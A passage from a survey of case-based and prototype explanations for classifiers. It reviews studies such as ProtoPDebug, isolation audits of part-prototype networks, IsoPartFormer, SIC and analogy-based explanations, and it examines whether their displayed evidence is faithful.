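Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025), in *LucidPPN*, object that a statement such as "color is important" doesn't tell people which colour. They instead build a network with separate branches for colour and for shape and texture. One branch scores the shape and texture of each part of the bird from a grey version of the photograph, and the other scores only the part's colour. The network then multiplies the two scores. In one photograph of a lazuli bunting, a part scored 0.8 for shape and texture and 0.9 for colour, which gave 0.72. The score for the species was the average over four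 parts, 0.86.

A viewer can now see from a low score whether the colour or the form failed to match. This separation is built into the model, so nobody has to estimate it afterwards. The grey branch still mixes shape and texture, and it is an ordinary encoder, with the usual uncertainty about what it responds to. It could also respond to traces of compression, which would remain in a grey photograph.

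### Training the network to match as people do

Designers can try to change how the network measures likeness instead of describing it. *Adversarial training* exposes a network to calculated noise during training so that the noise loses its effect. Hoffmann and colleagues tried it against their own attack. The share of photographs in which they could move a prototype fell from 99.5% to 34.0% with one encoder and from 93.0% to 27.0% with the other. But accuracy on normal photographs also fell sharply, from 75.8% to 56.3% with the first encoder and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the second.

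Compression was easier to deal with. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training photograph with a probability of one half, whatever its species, so compression no longer indicated the species. The new networks' accuracy on compressed and original test photographs differed by less than two points, and their similarity scores became much steadier, though not perfectly steady. This fix is simple, but it works only for disturbances the designer has thought of.

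PIP-Net applies the same idea more broadly by training its encoder to match corresponding patches in two altered versions of an image. Nauta and colleagues, who designed it, say this builds human perception into the training. They report that the resulting prototypes correlate with labelled parts of objects, and conclude that PIP-Net closes the "semantic gap" between the latent space and what people see.

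The training directly addresses only half of Hoffmann's condition. It teaches the encoder to match patches that look alike to a person, at least when they differ by one of the chosen alterations. It doesn't directly teach the encoder to avoid matching patches that look different, so a prototype could still respond to both heads and wings.

*Personalized Interpretability* found prototypes that mix different things in trained PIP-Nets. A program picked the ten prototypes whose best-matching patches fell into the most dissimilar groups, and 18 people judged whether each one was inconsistent. On average, they judged 91.7% of the ten inconsistent for birds. Other groups of 18 judged 86.1% inconsistent for cars and 70.6% for cats and dogs. These figures show that some inconsistent prototypes remained after training, but they don't estimate the share in the whole network, because the program was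 looking for the worst ones.

The same study then repaired the inconsistent prototypes. Users sorted each prototype's patches into two groups, and the program copied the prototype and trained each copy on one group. People judged 88.3% of the split bird prototypes more consistent than before. In a separate test with automatic splitting, the average share of a prototype's patches that showed its most common bird part rose from 84% to 90%, with no loss of accuracy. The method can make only two groups at a time, and for cats and dogs the users agreed with one another on only half of the sorting decisions.

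### Letting people reject a prototype

People can also use the displayed cases to find faults and remove them. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, designed a method called ProtoPDebug for this purpose. For each prototype in a ProtoPNet, the program shows the user the training photographs that match it best, with the matching regions marked. The user can reject a region, for instance because it shows a branch and not the bird, or approve it as a good one to keep. The program encodes these regions and trains the network further with an added penalty:

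$$\ell_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{v} \sum_{y=1}^{v} \; \max_{\mathbf{p} \in \mathbf{P}_y,\; \mathbf{f} \in F_y} \; s(\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{f})$$

Here *v* is the number of classes, **P**<sub>*y*</sub> holds the prototypes of class *y*, *F<sub>y</sub>* holds the vectors of the regions rejected for that class, and *s* is the network's similarity score. The penalty is large if any prototype remains close to a rejected region. A corresponding term rewards closeness to approved regions. One rejection applies to every photograph that contains the same fault, so the user doesn't have to mark irrelevant pixels in each photograph.

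In a controlled test, Bontempelli and colleagues added a coloured square to the training photographs of three of five species, using a different colour for each. The test photographs had no squares. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares and did badly on the test photographs. After three corrections, one per square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a network trained on clean photographs. Another method, which penalised prototypes for matching irrelevant pixels, did worse than ProtoPDebug even when it had a mask of those pixels for every training photograph.

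Natural faults were harder to correct. On five bird species whose backgrounds had misled the network, users' corrections raised the average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, from 0.56 to 0.62. The share of the prototypes' response that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.88. But after a correction stopped the network relying on the branches behind one species, it learned to use a chain that appeared in the photographs instead, and needed another correction. On chest X-rays, where networks had learned to recognise COVID-19 from markings and other traces of how the images were made, several rounds of correction raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement but still a poor score for a diagnostic tool.

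These results are the best support in this group of studies for showing people the cases, because the cases led to corrections that improved performance on new images. But a person can see squares, branches and chains. Bontempelli and colleagues acknowledge that debugging may be difficult if people can't understand what the network has learned, but say ProtoPNet already addresses this by tying its prototypes to real patches. The prototypes in the network trained on compressed photographs were also real patches. A user reviewing them would have seen a sparrow's head and approved it, and ProtoPDebug would then have trained the network to stay close to a vector that also encoded the compression.

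## Does the model's evidence come from the region it points to?

The similarity score for a prototype of a sparrow's head may come partly from the wing, the tail or the twig, even though a user who approves the prototype assumes it comes from the head. The box around the head marks the position of one vector in the encoder's grid, and that vector can carry information from anywhere in the photograph. Researchers call it *leakage* when an explanation attributes evidence from one region to another.

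### How a patch vector picks up the rest of the image

In a convolutional network, depth causes leakage. Each number in the first layer of 3-by-3 filters depends on a square of the photograph 3 pixels wide. Each number in the second layer combines nine neighbouring numbers from the first, so it depends on a square 5 pixels wide. Each time the network halves its grid, later layers widen the square twice as fast. In VGG16, one of the encoders Chen and colleagues used for ProtoPNet, the square is 212 pixels wide by the last layer, nearly the full 224-pixel width of the photograph.

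This square is the vector's *receptive field*. A vector near the middle of the 7 by 7 grid can depend on almost the entire picture, not just the 32 by 32 pixel patch corresponding to its grid cell. Pixels at the centre of the receptive field usually affect the vector most, because more paths through the network connect them to it.

ProtoPNet's display does not account for the receptive field. Enlarging the 7 by 7 similarity map makes it smoother but adds no information about which pixels produced each value, so the box drawn from it can leave out pixels that mattered and include others that did not.

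In a transformer, distance hardly matters at all. Each block of the network updates the vector of patch *i* with a mixture of the vectors of all patches, a step called self-attention:

$$\mathbf{z}_i' = \mathbf{z}_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\, V \mathbf{z}_j$$

The weights *a<sub>ij</sub>* add up to 1 for each patch, and *V* is a learned matrix. Suppose the first number in each vector represents the colour of the bill and the second represents the colour of the wing. The bill patch starts as (1, 0) and the wing patch as (0, 1). If *V* leaves vectors unchanged and the bill patch's weights are 0.7 for itself and 0.3 for the wing patch, its new vector is (1.7, 0.3). The vector at the bill's position now contains information about the wing's colour, and dozens of later blocks may mix the vectors further. A prototype can then match this vector because of the wing's colour, even though the display shows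 the bill.

### Early checks on convolutional networks

If the marked pixels produced a similarity score, blacking them out should lower it. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) tested this by blacking out up to 2% of each photograph, about the area of one cell in a 7 by 7 grid. Blacking out the pixels chosen by ProtoTree's own display left matches in test photographs with 95% of their similarity on average, only slightly less than the 98% left after blacking out random pixels. Blacking out the pixels chosen by prototype relevance propagation, a method that traces the score back through the layers, left only 65%.

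The faulty display made ProtoTree look worse than it was. It placed 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs almost entirely on the background, compared with 0.5% for relevance propagation. The green leaf that seemed to separate gray catbirds from black terns is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in the model than it first appeared. For a ProtoPNet trained on cropped photographs, the two methods gave similar figures, 8.8% and 8.0%.

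Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, altered only the pixels outside the box, using changes calculated to lower the score of the best-matching prototype. For ProtoPNet, that score fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy on CUB fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. As with the head that Hoffmann and colleagues matched to a stomach, such calculated changes show that pixels outside the box can affect a match, but not how much they usually do.

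Sacha and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how the network was trained. They hid random rectangles in the training photographs and penalised the network if its similarity map changed when everything outside the box it pointed to was removed. The score then fell by only 1.7% under the same attack, and accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at 76.5%.

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) proposes another remedy, which is to mark the receptive field itself. With VGG16, the marked region would often cover nearly the whole bird, so the designer also needs an encoder with a smaller receptive field. A receptive field that is too small can reduce accuracy.

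### The isolation audit

Transformers have since replaced convolutional encoders in many of these networks. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much such networks depend on leakage. To encode a region *in isolation*, they delete every patch outside it from the transformer's input, so self-attention cannot draw on them. The input still includes a few extra vectors that belong to no patch.

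They first ran the trained networks this way without changing them. A ProtoPNet with a transformer encoder fell from 82.9% to 42.6% accuracy on CUB, and ProtoViT fell from 82.5% to 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. They then retrained the last blocks and the classification layer on isolated regions to see how much accuracy each design could recover. ProtoPNet reached 54.3% and ProtoViT 15.4%.

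Two further measures work on the pixels and use the evidence that a network reports for each region. Let *e<sub>n</sub>* be the evidence credited to region *n* in the full photograph, *u<sub>n</sub>* the evidence credited to it once every other region is gone, and *v<sub>n</sub>* the evidence still credited to it once only region *n* is gone. Then

$$\text{cross-part conflation} = \frac{\sum_n |u_n - e_n|}{\sum_n |e_n|} \qquad \text{retained evidence} = \frac{\sum_n |v_n|}{\sum_n |e_n|}$$

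Cross-part conflation is the share of a region's evidence that changes when the other regions are removed. Retained evidence is the share that remains when the region itself is removed. If each region's evidence came only from its own pixels, conflation would be zero and retained evidence would be low.

Suppose a network credits 4 points to a bird's bill and 2 to its wing. With everything else removed, the bill scores 3 and the wing 1.5. The scores have fallen by 1 and 0.5, so conflation is 1.5 / 6, or 25%. If removing each part instead leaves a score of 3.2 at the bill's position and 1.6 at the wing's, retained evidence is 4.8 / 6, or 80%.

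The audit covered four other networks. ProtoPFormer matches prototypes to small neighbourhoods of patches. PDiscoFormer and a network by Zhu and colleagues divide the bird into parts that they discover without labels. SOP encodes groups of features separately by design. The last two columns come from 200 test photographs in which the average colour replaced the removed pixels.

| Network | Original accuracy | Regions isolated | After retraining | Cross-part conflation | Retained evidence |
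|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 20.7% | 85.6% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 11.6% |

After the auditors painted over a part, ProtoPNet still assigned 83.7% of the original evidence to that position. A user would see a box around a blank patch and a score nearly as high as before.

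### What else could explain the collapse?

The networks' training images never showed a bill alone, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliar input. Retraining is the best check on this, and it recovered only 11.7 of the 40.3 points of accuracy that ProtoPNet had lost. But the auditors retrained only the last blocks and the classification layer, and a network trained on isolated regions from the start might do better. The pixel measures also use unnatural images, but ProtoPNet retained most of its evidence whether the part was replaced with blur (86.6%) or noise (75.9%).

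The accuracy figures after retraining mix the effect of isolation with that of new training settings, because Tomczyk and colleagues could use their own settings if these worked better than the original ones. They report that retraining recovers only part of the lost accuracy, with SOP as the exception. But PDiscoFormer also finished above its original accuracy on two other datasets, rising from 50.6% to 84.7% on aircraft and from 85.6% to 88.1% on cars. The original network was probably poorly trained for the aircraft dataset, since isolation is unlikely to have made it better at recognising aircraft.

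The choice of regions also affects the result. A ProtoViT prototype covers at most four small patches, which may contain too little of a bird to identify it. When the auditors gave ProtoViT the larger parts from their own method, its accuracy in isolation was 44.8%. They take this as proof that their procedure did not cause the collapse. It also shows that the 0.7% figure reflects the size of the regions as much as leakage. Even with the larger parts, ProtoViT lost 37.7 points.

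ProtoViT's evidence for a region changed by only 9.8% when the rest of the photograph was removed, but 82.5% of it remained when the region itself was removed. This may be because ProtoViT gives high scores even to blank regions. If a bird's bill scores 3.0 and a plain grey square scores 2.5, replacing the bill with the square leaves 83% of the score, even though none of it came from elsewhere in the picture, and the 0.5-point difference may be enough to decide the label.

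The auditors also have an interest in the outcome, since they propose a rival network, IsoPartFormer, that passes their audit by design. Their most convincing result compares two versions of that network. The version trained with ordinary self-attention failed like the other networks, with 20.4% conflation and 86.0% retained evidence, while the isolated version had no conflation and 5.9% retained evidence. Both versions use the same parts and scoring formula, so self-attention can explain the difference between them, but a high floor or an odd choice of regions can't.

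### When a head stands for the whole bird

Information can leak from other parts of the same object as well as from the background, as Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) report in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. Metonymy is a figure of speech in which one thing stands for another connected with it, as "the crown" stands for the monarchy. In their experiments, the vectors at a bird's head also contained information about its wings and legs.

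They tested encoders that other researchers had trained on large image collections, before anyone added prototypes. A program divided each bird into parts and averaged the vectors within each part. For every part, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict labelled attributes of the whole bird, such as wing colour or bill shape. *Part specificity* is the average precision of these predictions when the vector comes from the part the attribute describes, minus the average precision when it comes from other parts. A score near zero means that, for example, the head vector predicts wing colour about as well as the wing vector does.

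Natural correlations between parts could also cause a low score. Many birds have matching heads and wings, so a blue head suggests blue wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore computed every score twice. With *late masking*, the encoder processed the whole photograph and the program selected the part afterwards, as prototype networks do. With *early masking*, patches could exchange information only within their own part. Natural correlations remain in both versions, but early masking removes the leakage.

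For DINOv3, a widely used encoder, switching from late to early masking raised part specificity from 0.019 to 0.070 on birds and from 0.036 to 0.266 on photographs of faces. Across the seven encoders that allowed both versions, early masking multiplied the score by 1.2 to 3.7 for birds and by 4 to 15 for faces. The effect was probably larger for faces because wearing a hat is only weakly related to smiling, whereas the colours of a bird's head and wings are often correlated.

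These results show that each part's vector contains information about the whole object, but not that a particular classifier uses it. The isolation audit provides evidence that classifiers do use it, at least in the networks it covered, and the metonymy study makes it less likely that a badly chosen prototype layer was the cause.

Where a network finds its evidence can matter more in medicine than in identifying birds, since a network might recognise a collapsed lung by the drain a doctor has already inserted. Aniraj and colleagues checked how often the part of a chest X-ray that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped with the area radiologists had outlined. With an encoder trained specially for chest X-rays, the two overlapped 53% of the time with late masking and 62% with early masking. Any overlap counted, so even the higher figure is a modest success.

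### Keeping the parts separate

The obvious remedy is to separate the parts before the encoder mixes them. *ProtoMask* (2025) restricts the display to a segmented part of the object, such as the head, which limits how far off an imprecise heat map can be. Its results depend on the quality of the segmentation.

Aniraj and colleagues built a network whose first stage finds the parts and whose second stage encodes each part separately and predicts attributes from it. The second stage was almost as accurate as an ordinary single-stage network on birds, but it scored 63.5 on faces, compared with the ordinary network's 72.0, and 81.0 on X-rays, compared with 87.6. Adding the two stages' predictions together raised all three scores above the ordinary network's. But the first stage still leaks information from outside each part, so the combined prediction no longer comes only from isolated parts.

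The best two-stage version also raised the overlap with the radiologists' outlines from 58% to 76%. Isolation alone doesn't explain this gain, because another version with equally strict isolation reached only 56%. The better version, which was trained differently, learned to enlarge its parts until they covered both lungs, and a larger part is more likely to touch an outline by chance. The two-stage network is about half as fast.

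IsoPartFormer, the network that Tomczyk and colleagues propose, applies isolation to classification:

1. A program separates the object from its background and divides it into six parts, which it learns to find without labels.
2. A transformer encodes each part using only that part's patches. It records their positions relative to the centre of the part, so they don't reveal where in the photograph the part was.
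3. For each of the 15 possible pairs of parts, the last few blocks of the transformer process both parts together. This recovers some information about how parts relate, and the network credits it openly to the pair.
4. The network compares every part and every pair with a learned prototype for each class, and adds up the results.

The contribution of part *k* to the score of class *c* is

$$z_c^{(k)} = s\, w_k \left( \cos(\mathbf{f}_k, \mathbf{P}_{ck}) - 1 \right)$$

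where **f**<sub>*k*</sub> is the part's vector, **P**<sub>*ck*</sub> the prototype, *w<sub>k</sub>* the share of the object that the part covers and *s* a learned scale. A perfect match contributes zero and anything less subtracts points. Suppose that *s* is 20 and a head covers 0.3 of the bird. If its cosine similarity is 0.9 for a cliff swallow and 0.7 for a barn swallow, it contributes −0.6 to the first score and −1.8 to the second. The head therefore favours the cliff swallow by 1.2 points. The explanation lists such differences for every part and pair, measured against the average of the three closest rival classes.

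Isolation lowered accuracy only slightly. IsoPartFormer was 91.9% accurate on CUB, against 92.6% for the same model with ordinary self-attention. A version with a smaller encoder reached 90.7%, still above all six audited networks, so encoder size doesn't explain the whole advantage over them.

To test faithfulness, Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts from photographs and compared the effect with the contribution each network had assigned to those parts. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer. Among the other networks, PDiscoFormer had the highest correlation, at 0.34, while ProtoPNet had 0.17 and ProtoViT had 0.11. SOP had only 0.04 despite its low leakage, so keeping regions separate does not by itself make the assigned contributions accurate.

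IsoPartFormer's design gives it an advantage in this test. Its score is a sum of separate terms, so removing a part changes only the terms for that part and its pairs, which makes a high correlation almost inevitable. The design is still useful, because a user can use the explanation to estimate well what would happen without the wing. The other networks' explanations would usually mislead the user.

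Another test replaced one part of a bird with the same part from a bird of another species. On the datasets of closely related classes, the term for the new part pointed to the class that part came from in 57% to 80% of cases, and to the original bird's class in at most 0.5%. The terms for the other parts hardly changed.

The claim that each term depends only on its own patches is slightly too strong, because the rest of the image can still affect a term in two ways. IsoPartFormer finds its parts with features from an ordinary transformer that processes the whole image, so something elsewhere in the photograph could shift the border of the head. The weight *w<sub>k</sub>* also depends on the size of the entire bird. Neither influence is likely to carry much information about the species.

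Isolation leaves a larger gap because it shows where the evidence comes from but not what it is. IsoPartFormer could correctly attribute a classification to the head even if the transformer had responded to traces of JPEG compression in the head's pixels. Its explanation also shows similar heads from training photographs, but these only illustrate the match, which the network makes by comparing the head with a learned vector. Only a small pilot study tested whether viewers can tell what the matching heads have in common.

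### Tracing a similarity back to pixels

*SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that lets its encoder mix information from the whole image and then calculates how much each pixel contributed. The network is more plainly case-based than IsoPartFormer. Each class has only a few *support vectors*, three in most of the experiments, so a user has few cases to look at. Each support vector is the encoder's output for a real training image. To choose these images, SIC groups the training images of a class into clusters and picks the one closest to the centre of each cluster. To classify a new image, it measures the image's similarity to every support vector and adds up the similarities for each class.

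The pixel contributions come from the B-cos network, a type of encoder that other researchers had developed. In an ordinary network, a unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. A B-cos unit with input **x** and a weight vector **w** of length 1 computes

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert \, |\cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{w})|^{B} \, \text{sgn}(\cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{w}))$$

where sgn is the sign of the cosine. The output is large only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. For any particular input, one can rewrite this as an ordinary weighted sum, and a stack of such layers as a single large one. Each pixel then has a contribution, its value times its weight, and the contributions add up exactly to the output.

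Wolf and colleagues prove that these contributions satisfy six standard rules for explanations. For example, the contributions must add up to the output, and an input must have a nonzero contribution if changing it changes the output. The proof treats the weights as fixed, but in a B-cos network the weights depend on the input.

For example, consider a single unit with *B* = 2, as in SIC, and **w** = (1, 0). The input (3, 4) has a length of 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with **w**, so the output is 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. Written as a weighted sum, the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4, so the second input contributes zero. Changing the second input from 4 to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The second input contributes zero both before and after the change, yet changing it raises the output by 1.2.

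The contributions therefore describe exactly how the model calculated its result for one picture, but they may not reliably show what would happen if the picture changed. Pixels that appear blank on the map can still affect the result by changing the weights of other pixels. Nevertheless, when researchers removed parts from the artificial birds in the FunnyBirds test, SIC scored 0.72 out of 1 for how well its claimed contributions matched the effects of the removals, compared with 0.24 for ProtoPNet.

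SIC reached 83.5% accuracy on 120 dog breeds, compared with 87.2% for an ordinary network with the same type of encoder. On chest X-rays, SIC reached 79.1% and the ordinary network reached 79.8%.

SIC draws one map for the new image and one for each support image, but it doesn't show which pixels in one correspond to which pixels in the other. It compares the images as vectors of 128 unnamed numbers. Some maps cover so much of the picture that they explain little, and Wolf and colleagues call several of their X-ray maps hard to interpret for this reason. Even with a sharp map, a viewer has to guess what the bright spots have in common. In one support image for the class "person", the strongest contributions came from two ceiling lights, and Wolf and colleagues suggest this was because the network had learned to detect eyes.

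## Do annotated cases or explicit analogies give clearer reasons?

Designers can try to clarify what two cases have in common by attaching more information to each one. A stored photograph of a skin lesion might have only the label "malignant", or it might also have a named attribute, such as irregular streaks, or a doctor's written reasons for the diagnosis. The program could also present an analogy in which this lesion differs from a benign one in the same way that an earlier malignant lesion differed from another benign one.

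If a case has only a label, the viewer has to work out why it is relevant. An attribute or a written rationale names something the two lesions might share, and a stated relation links a difference in features to a difference in diagnosis. But a doctor's note of "irregular streaks" describes the lesion, and the network may have matched it on colour. The note explains the network's answer only if the answer depends on the streaks.

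### Likeness of surface and likeness of structure

According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner's 1983 theory of *structure mapping*, an analogy matches the relations within two systems rather than their appearance. An atom looks nothing like the solar system, but the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets, and in both systems the central body attracts the smaller ones around it. A red apple and a red ball share a colour and a shape, but knowing about one tells you little about the other.

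*Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) summarises the conditions that Gentner and later writers set for a good analogy. Each element on one side of the analogy must pair with exactly one on the other. The same relationships must hold on both sides, and they must form a connected system, so that a person can use the familiar side to infer something about the unfamiliar one.

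Comparing image patches has no such requirements. Two tumours may look different under a microscope, but a pathologist could call them alike because both have broken through the layer of tissue that should contain them. A network that compares patches might instead match each tumour with harmless tissue of a similar colour.

### Analogical proportions

An *analogical proportion*, written *a*:*b*::*c*:*d*, is a relation between four items in which "*a* differs from *b* as *c* differs from *d*". If every feature is either 0 or 1, one can check the proportion feature by feature. It holds for a feature when the change from *a* to *b* is the same as the change from *c* to *d*, which is true for six of the 16 possible combinations of four values: 0000, 0011, 0101, 1010, 1100 and 1111.

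Suppose a hospital has records of three patients and wants to predict whether a fourth will react badly to treatment.

| Patient | Takes drug A | Takes drug B | Over 60 | Bad reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| *b* | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| *d* | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? |

The first three rows determine which patient *d* would complete the proportion. Patients *a* and *b* have the same value for drug A, so *d* must have the same value as *c*, which is 0. For drug B, the value rises from 0 to 1 between *a* and *b*, so it must also rise between *c* and *d*. The first three patients are all over 60, so *d* must be too. This gives *d* = (0, 1, 1), which is the new patient. The same rule applies to the outcome, which changes from "no" to "yes" between *a* and *b*, so the prediction for *d* is "yes".

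This explanation is clearer than a similar case because it singles out drug B, but it could be wrong. The analogy assumes that drug B has the same effect with or without drug A, and the three cases can't show whether it does. If the reaction occurs only when someone takes both drugs, patients *a*, *b* and *c* would still have the outcomes they had, but *d* would not have the reaction.

Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, proposes using such proportions to explain classifiers. For features measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the proportion becomes a matter of degree. On each feature *i*, the degree is

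$$v_i = 1 - \left| (a_i - b_i) - (c_i - d_i) \right|$$

if the two differences have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. The overall degree is the average over all features. If *a* exceeds *b* by 0.3 on one feature and *c* exceeds *d* by 0.2, the degree for that feature is 0.9.

Hüllermeier's example uses 172 mathematics journals, sorted into four quality categories and scored on five measures such as citations and number of articles. The manager of a journal rated B may not accept a similar B journal as an explanation, because the small difference between the two might be enough for an A. An analogy might show the manager that publishing 100 more articles a year can make the difference between a B and an A. It would present two other journals that differ only in that the one rated A publishes 100 more articles a year than the one rated B, and then an A journal that exceeds the manager's own by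 the same amount.

The three journals in an analogy needn't resemble the one in question, so there are far more possible analogies than close neighbours. With 171 other journals, there are about 4.9 million ways to pick three in order. This makes it easy to find an analogy that supports the predicted category, and probably also one that supports a different category. In one version of Hüllermeier's method, the strongest analogies vote on the label, so those that favour another category count against the predicted one. He also suggests adding analogies to another model's output, but a designer could then display only those that support the label. Hüllermeier leaves open how to choose the best analogy. He calls his evidence anecdotal and recommends a study with experts in the relevant field.

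A framework published in 2024 also adds analogies after the decision, but it counts how often they hold. To explain why an item *d* belongs to its class, the program finds a similar item *c* from another class. It then collects pairs of items that differ in the same way as *c* and *d*, and reports how often the class also changes. In the example of the two drugs, among pairs of patients who differ only in drug B, the outcome would change for those on drug A and stay the same for the others, so the doctor could see from a low count that drug B alone is not the reason. The framework's designers judged the explanations plausible and understandable after experiments on artificial and real tables of data. Those experiments don't show whether the counts match the reasons for a network's answer when the network reached it in another way.

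### Learning the difference between two classes

Hüllermeier warns that features lose their meaning when a program combines them into new ones, as an encoder does. In *Applying Class-to-Class Siamese Networks to Explain Classifications with Supportive and Contrastive Cases*, Ye, Leake and colleagues nevertheless use neural networks to learn what distinguishes two classes. Each network handles one ordered pair of classes, such as handwritten 5s and 6s. Two identical encoders turn two images into vectors, the network subtracts one vector from the other, and further layers score how well the difference fits the pattern "from a 5 to a 6". Ten digits need up to 100 networks. The networks they report on were right on 96.9% to 99.4% of test pairs.

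To classify a new digit, the program pairs it with stored digits and scores each pair using the networks that learned what members of one class have in common. The highest-scoring pair supplies both the label and the case shown, so the comparison itself computes the decision. Networks for two different classes can add a contrasting case.

Ye and colleagues give a psychiatric example of the kind of explanation they have in mind: a patient is judged not to have schizophrenia because his delusions are far less bizarre than those of a known schizophrenic patient. Their network couldn't produce that explanation, because it outputs a number between 0 and 1, calculated from unnamed features. A person comparing the two cases would have to supply the word "bizarre". The explanations they offer are example pictures of digits, including a badly written 5 that the network mistook for a 6.

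### Do analogies help laypeople?

To test analogies on people, He and colleagues first asked 100 crowd workers to write 600 of them from templates. A typical one was that chocolate and ice cream are a definite sign of high-calorie food, as a duvet is a definite sign of a bed. Five people with some knowledge of machine learning then rated about half of the analogies. In 69% of the valid ratings, they judged the analogy factually correct, sometimes only after swapping its two terms.

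The correct analogies scored 4.19 out of 5 for familiarity and 4.11 for simplicity, but only 3.01 for how similar the relations were and 2.66 for how well the elements matched. The two lowest-scoring qualities are the ones Gentner's theory emphasises, and they also seemed to matter less than simplicity to whether raters found an analogy helpful. The raters often disagreed, so these scores are rough.

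In the main experiment, 280 people judged whether 14 skin lesions were malignant or benign. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was right about ten lesions. Some people saw only its answer. Others also saw which medical features it had counted as strong or moderate evidence, or a sentence such as "Streaks - type 1 is definitely a sign of malignant". Two other groups got the same kind of sentence with an analogy, either automatically or on request. For streaks, the analogy was that a beak is a definite sign of a bird.

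| What people saw | Final accuracy | Accuracy after first disagreeing with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 63% | 50% |
| Features and strength of evidence | 64% | 49% |
| Sentences about the features | 65% | 65% |
| Sentences and analogies | 62% | 51% |
| Sentences, analogies on request | 63% | 55% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed. When people had first disagreed with the AI, the plain sentences helped significantly, mainly because people accepted more of the AI's correct advice. People who saw the analogies as well did significantly worse than those who saw only the sentences. The analogies also didn't help people learn which features indicate cancer, and only 39% of those who could see the analogies found them helpful.

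This is good evidence against these particular analogies, but a weak test of analogy in general. The program picked each analogy at random from a curated list of 37, matching only the type and strength of the relation, so the beak would have worked as well for any other definite sign. It shares only one relation with the streaks, so a person can't use it to infer anything about why streaks indicate cancer or how the AI detected them.

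### Named concepts can leak too

The AI in this experiment was a *concept bottleneck model*, which first scores an input on a list of named concepts and then computes the label from those scores. If *c<sub>i</sub>* is the score for concept *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* its weight, the concept contributes

$$s_i = w_i c_i$$

He and colleagues called a contribution strong if its size was at least 0.5 and moderate if it was between 0.1 and 0.5. The phrase "definitely a sign of malignant" therefore meant that the concept contributed a large amount to the model's sum, and the AI could still be wrong.

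Such a model can give a clearer reason than a pair of matching patches because the concept has a name. A doctor who sees no streaks can dispute the score, and anyone can recalculate the label without it. But the encoder that computes the score can respond to things other than the named concept. Suppose doctors tend to place a ruler beside suspicious lesions, and the ruler's markings raise the score for streaks from 0.3 to 0.8. With a weight of 0.9, the contribution rises from 0.27 to 0.72, and the explanation changes from moderate to strong evidence of streaks. The arithmetic is correct, but much of the evidence comes from the ruler, through a leakage between concepts much like the leakage between regions of an image.

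Accurate labels don't rule out that the model relies on the ruler, since the ruler may well help it predict. A better check is to remove the streaks and the ruler from a photograph separately and see which removal lowers the score.

### Cases made of text

Written cases might seem easier to understand because a reader can point to the words that two sentences share. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) is a prototype network that detects propaganda in sentences from news articles. It uses the language model BART as its encoder and computes the label from the distances between the sentence's vector and 20 learned prototypes. One prototype represents ordinary sentences, which have little in common except that they contain no propaganda. The network matched BART's score (an average F1 of 0.75), while a version without this prototype scored 0.62.

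The prototypes are not real sentences, so the program displays the training sentence closest to each of the most influential prototypes. For a sentence about a scandal that had set off a "feeding frenzy", it found one that called an investigation a "witch hunt". Das and colleagues highlight the loaded phrases and name the propaganda technique each training sentence uses, which makes the likeness obvious. But human annotators, not the network, marked those phrases and techniques. The network could have matched the sentences because both concern American political scandals.

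The participants in their user study saw the sentences without highlights. Without the network's help, people correctly judged whether a sentence contained propaganda 59% of the time. When they saw the network's answer and its examples, they were right 84% of the time on sentences the network had classified correctly and 26% of the time on those it had misclassified. The display evidently persuaded people whether the network was right or wrong.

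In another task, people saw only the examples and had to predict the network's answer. They were right 50% of the time with the network's own examples and 43.3% with random ones. Das and colleagues conclude that the examples help people understand the model, but a simpler explanation is that the network's examples made people more willing to guess, but no more accurate when they did. People declined to predict for 8% of the sentences with the network's examples and 23.3% with random ones. When they did predict, they were right about 54% of the time with the network's examples and 56% with random ones.

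Internet memes widen the gap between surface and structure, because the point of a meme often depends on cultural knowledge. In *Explainable Classification of Internet Memes*, Thakur, Ilievski and colleagues built two programs to detect misogynous and hateful memes. One classifies a meme with an ordinary neural network, then looks up similar training memes. The other gives a meme the label of its closest prototype, so the case determines the answer. Training was supposed to find a few typical memes for each class, but it made every training meme a prototype, so the second program in effect searches for the single nearest neighbour.

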